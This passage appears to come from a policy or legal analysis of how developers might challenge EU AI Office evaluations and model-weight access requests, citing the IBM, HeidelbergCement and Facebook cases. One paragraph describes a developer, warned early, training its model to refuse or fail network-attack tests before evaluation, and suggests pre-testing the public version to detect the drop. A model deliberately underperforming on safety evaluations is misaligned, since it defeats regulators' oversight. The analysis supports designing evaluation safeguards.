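The best argument for letting developers object early is that some harm from a review is permanent. A court can cancel a fine and order repayment, but annulling an access decision will not erase what an evaluator has learned about how a model works or recover weights stolen from a tester's computer.

The need to protect secrets is a strong argument for letting a developer bring an early challenge to a request for model weights or source code. It is a much weaker argument against opening an evaluation, because the AI Office can open one without receiving any secrets. The developer has an interest in an early challenge only once the Commission asks for information that is not public.

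Reviews can also cause delay and damage a company's reputation. An evaluation does not legally prevent a release, but a developer might postpone one to avoid launching a model while officials are testing it. Customers may assume that a model under review is unsafe. A legal challenge would be a poor remedy for reputational harm, because Article 92 does not require the AI Office to announce an evaluation, and a court case would make it public. Bloomberg's report on expected proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic also shows that a company can get bad publicity before proceedings open.

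IBM argued, more practically, that early review would reduce the risk of a court annulling the final decision because of a mistake at the start. If the AI Office misread its powers, it would be better to find out before spending months on tests. The argument is strongest for questions that do not depend on the test results, such as whether the research exemption covers an unreleased model.

### The case against one

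The main drawback of an early challenge is that people keep using the model until the challenge is decided. In the earlier example, reviewing a flagged model has an expected gain of about €46 million. If that gain accrues evenly over a year, a two-week delay loses about €1.75 million of it, and a one-year delay loses all of it.

An early challenge also warns the developer. If the company with the hacking result learned that the AI Office planned to test the model on network attacks, it could train the model to refuse or fail those tasks before the evaluation. The access decision would give it some warning anyway, but a long dispute would give it much more time. The AI Office can reduce this problem by testing the public version first and saving the answers. It could then see whether performance dropped suddenly after the developer received notice.

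The objection about timing in *IBM* also applies strongly to AI. A dispute over whether the AI Office has enough evidence that a model is dangerous would soon become a dispute over whether the model is dangerous, which the evaluation is supposed to determine. The company could oppose a full test on the grounds that none had been done.

The Commission argued in *IBM* that companies benefit from waiting to bring a challenge. If they could challenge every step, they might have to do so or lose the right to object later. A developer with a large legal department could manage this more easily than a small developer.

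These arguments are good reasons to refuse a separate challenge to the opening, but weaker reasons to make a developer hand over its most valuable files before anyone has heard its objections.

### Written comments without a pause

The simplest compromise would let the developer comment briefly in writing before an access decision, while the AI Office continues any work that doesn't need the developer's help. The Commission did something similar in the cement case, when it sent HeidelbergCement a draft questionnaire on 8 November 2010 and had the company's comments by 16 November.

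If all testing stopped for two weeks, the delay might cost more than it was worth. In the example, where a review costs €5 million, the comments would have to avert about 35% of reviews to recover the €1.75 million, which seems unlikely. But if evaluators spend those two weeks testing the public version, they avoid much of that cost, and the comments need to improve the later stages only a little to justify the delay.

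A developer could contest the opening fairly easily, for example by pointing out that the Commission has asked for an outdated version of the model, that the developer has already run the planned test and kept the records, or that evaluators could examine the weights on its premises without taking a copy. The Commission's draft should describe the access it wants but leave out the test questions. It should also name the proposed experts, so that the developer can object before those experts see anything.

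The weakness is that the Commission could ignore the comments. Requiring it to answer the main objections in its access decision would help, because a court could then check the answers.

### Court review limited to legality

If the developer goes to court, the judges could review only whether the AI Office followed the law. They would check whether one of the two grounds applied, whether the Office consulted the Board, whether the Commission gave adequate reasons, and whether the access matched the purpose. They would not decide whether the model was dangerous, so the parties would largely avoid arguing that question before the evidence exists.

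Challenging the legality of an opening in court is still slow, as the cement case shows. Unless the court suspended the opening, it would usually rule after the tests were finished, so the ruling would protect the next developer better than the one that sued.

A court ruling that comes after the evaluation could still affect how the Commission uses the results. In competition cases, the Commission cannot use evidence from an inspection if the court annuls the decision that ordered it. That rule seems fair for fines but would be much harder to defend for safety measures. If evaluators with unlawful access discovered that a model could help an amateur make a pathogen, the Commission should not have to ignore that finding. A sensible rule would exclude the results from proceedings for a fine but let the Commission use them to request urgent safeguards and justify a new, lawful evaluation.

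### Urgent court relief

A developer that cannot wait can ask the court to suspend an access decision. Under the Court of Justice's order in *International Business Machines Corporation v Commission of The European Communities* (1981), the company must have a prima facie case and must need the suspension urgently to avoid serious and irreversible damage. The suspension must also be provisional, so that it does not prejudge the final ruling. IBM complained that it would have to defend itself against a statement of objections that the Commission had no authority to send, and the court refused to suspend the procedure.

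A developer ordered to hand over a copy of its weights could argue more strongly than IBM did that the damage would be irreversible. The Commission would reply that its experts must keep the material confidential and maintain security protocols. A general fear of leaks would probably not be enough to answer that, so the developer would need to show a specific weakness in those arrangements.

Courts can also change the conditions of access without blocking it. In 2020, Facebook challenged a European Commission demand for internal documents, some of which contained sensitive personal information. The president of the General Court suspended the demand in July. In October he let it continue, but required the Commission to examine sensitive documents unrelated to Facebook's business in a virtual data room, where the company's lawyers could take part. A judge could similarly require evaluators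 to inspect a model's weights on the developer's own secure computers.

Of these options, urgent relief best addresses the harm that developers can most reasonably complain about. It would work best if the court suspended only the contested part of an access decision and let ordinary testing continue. In the Facebook case, the final arrangement took more than three months, which is too long for a model with millions of users. The Commission could avoid much of that delay by offering on-site inspection from the start and asking for a copy of the weights only if on-site inspection was not enough.
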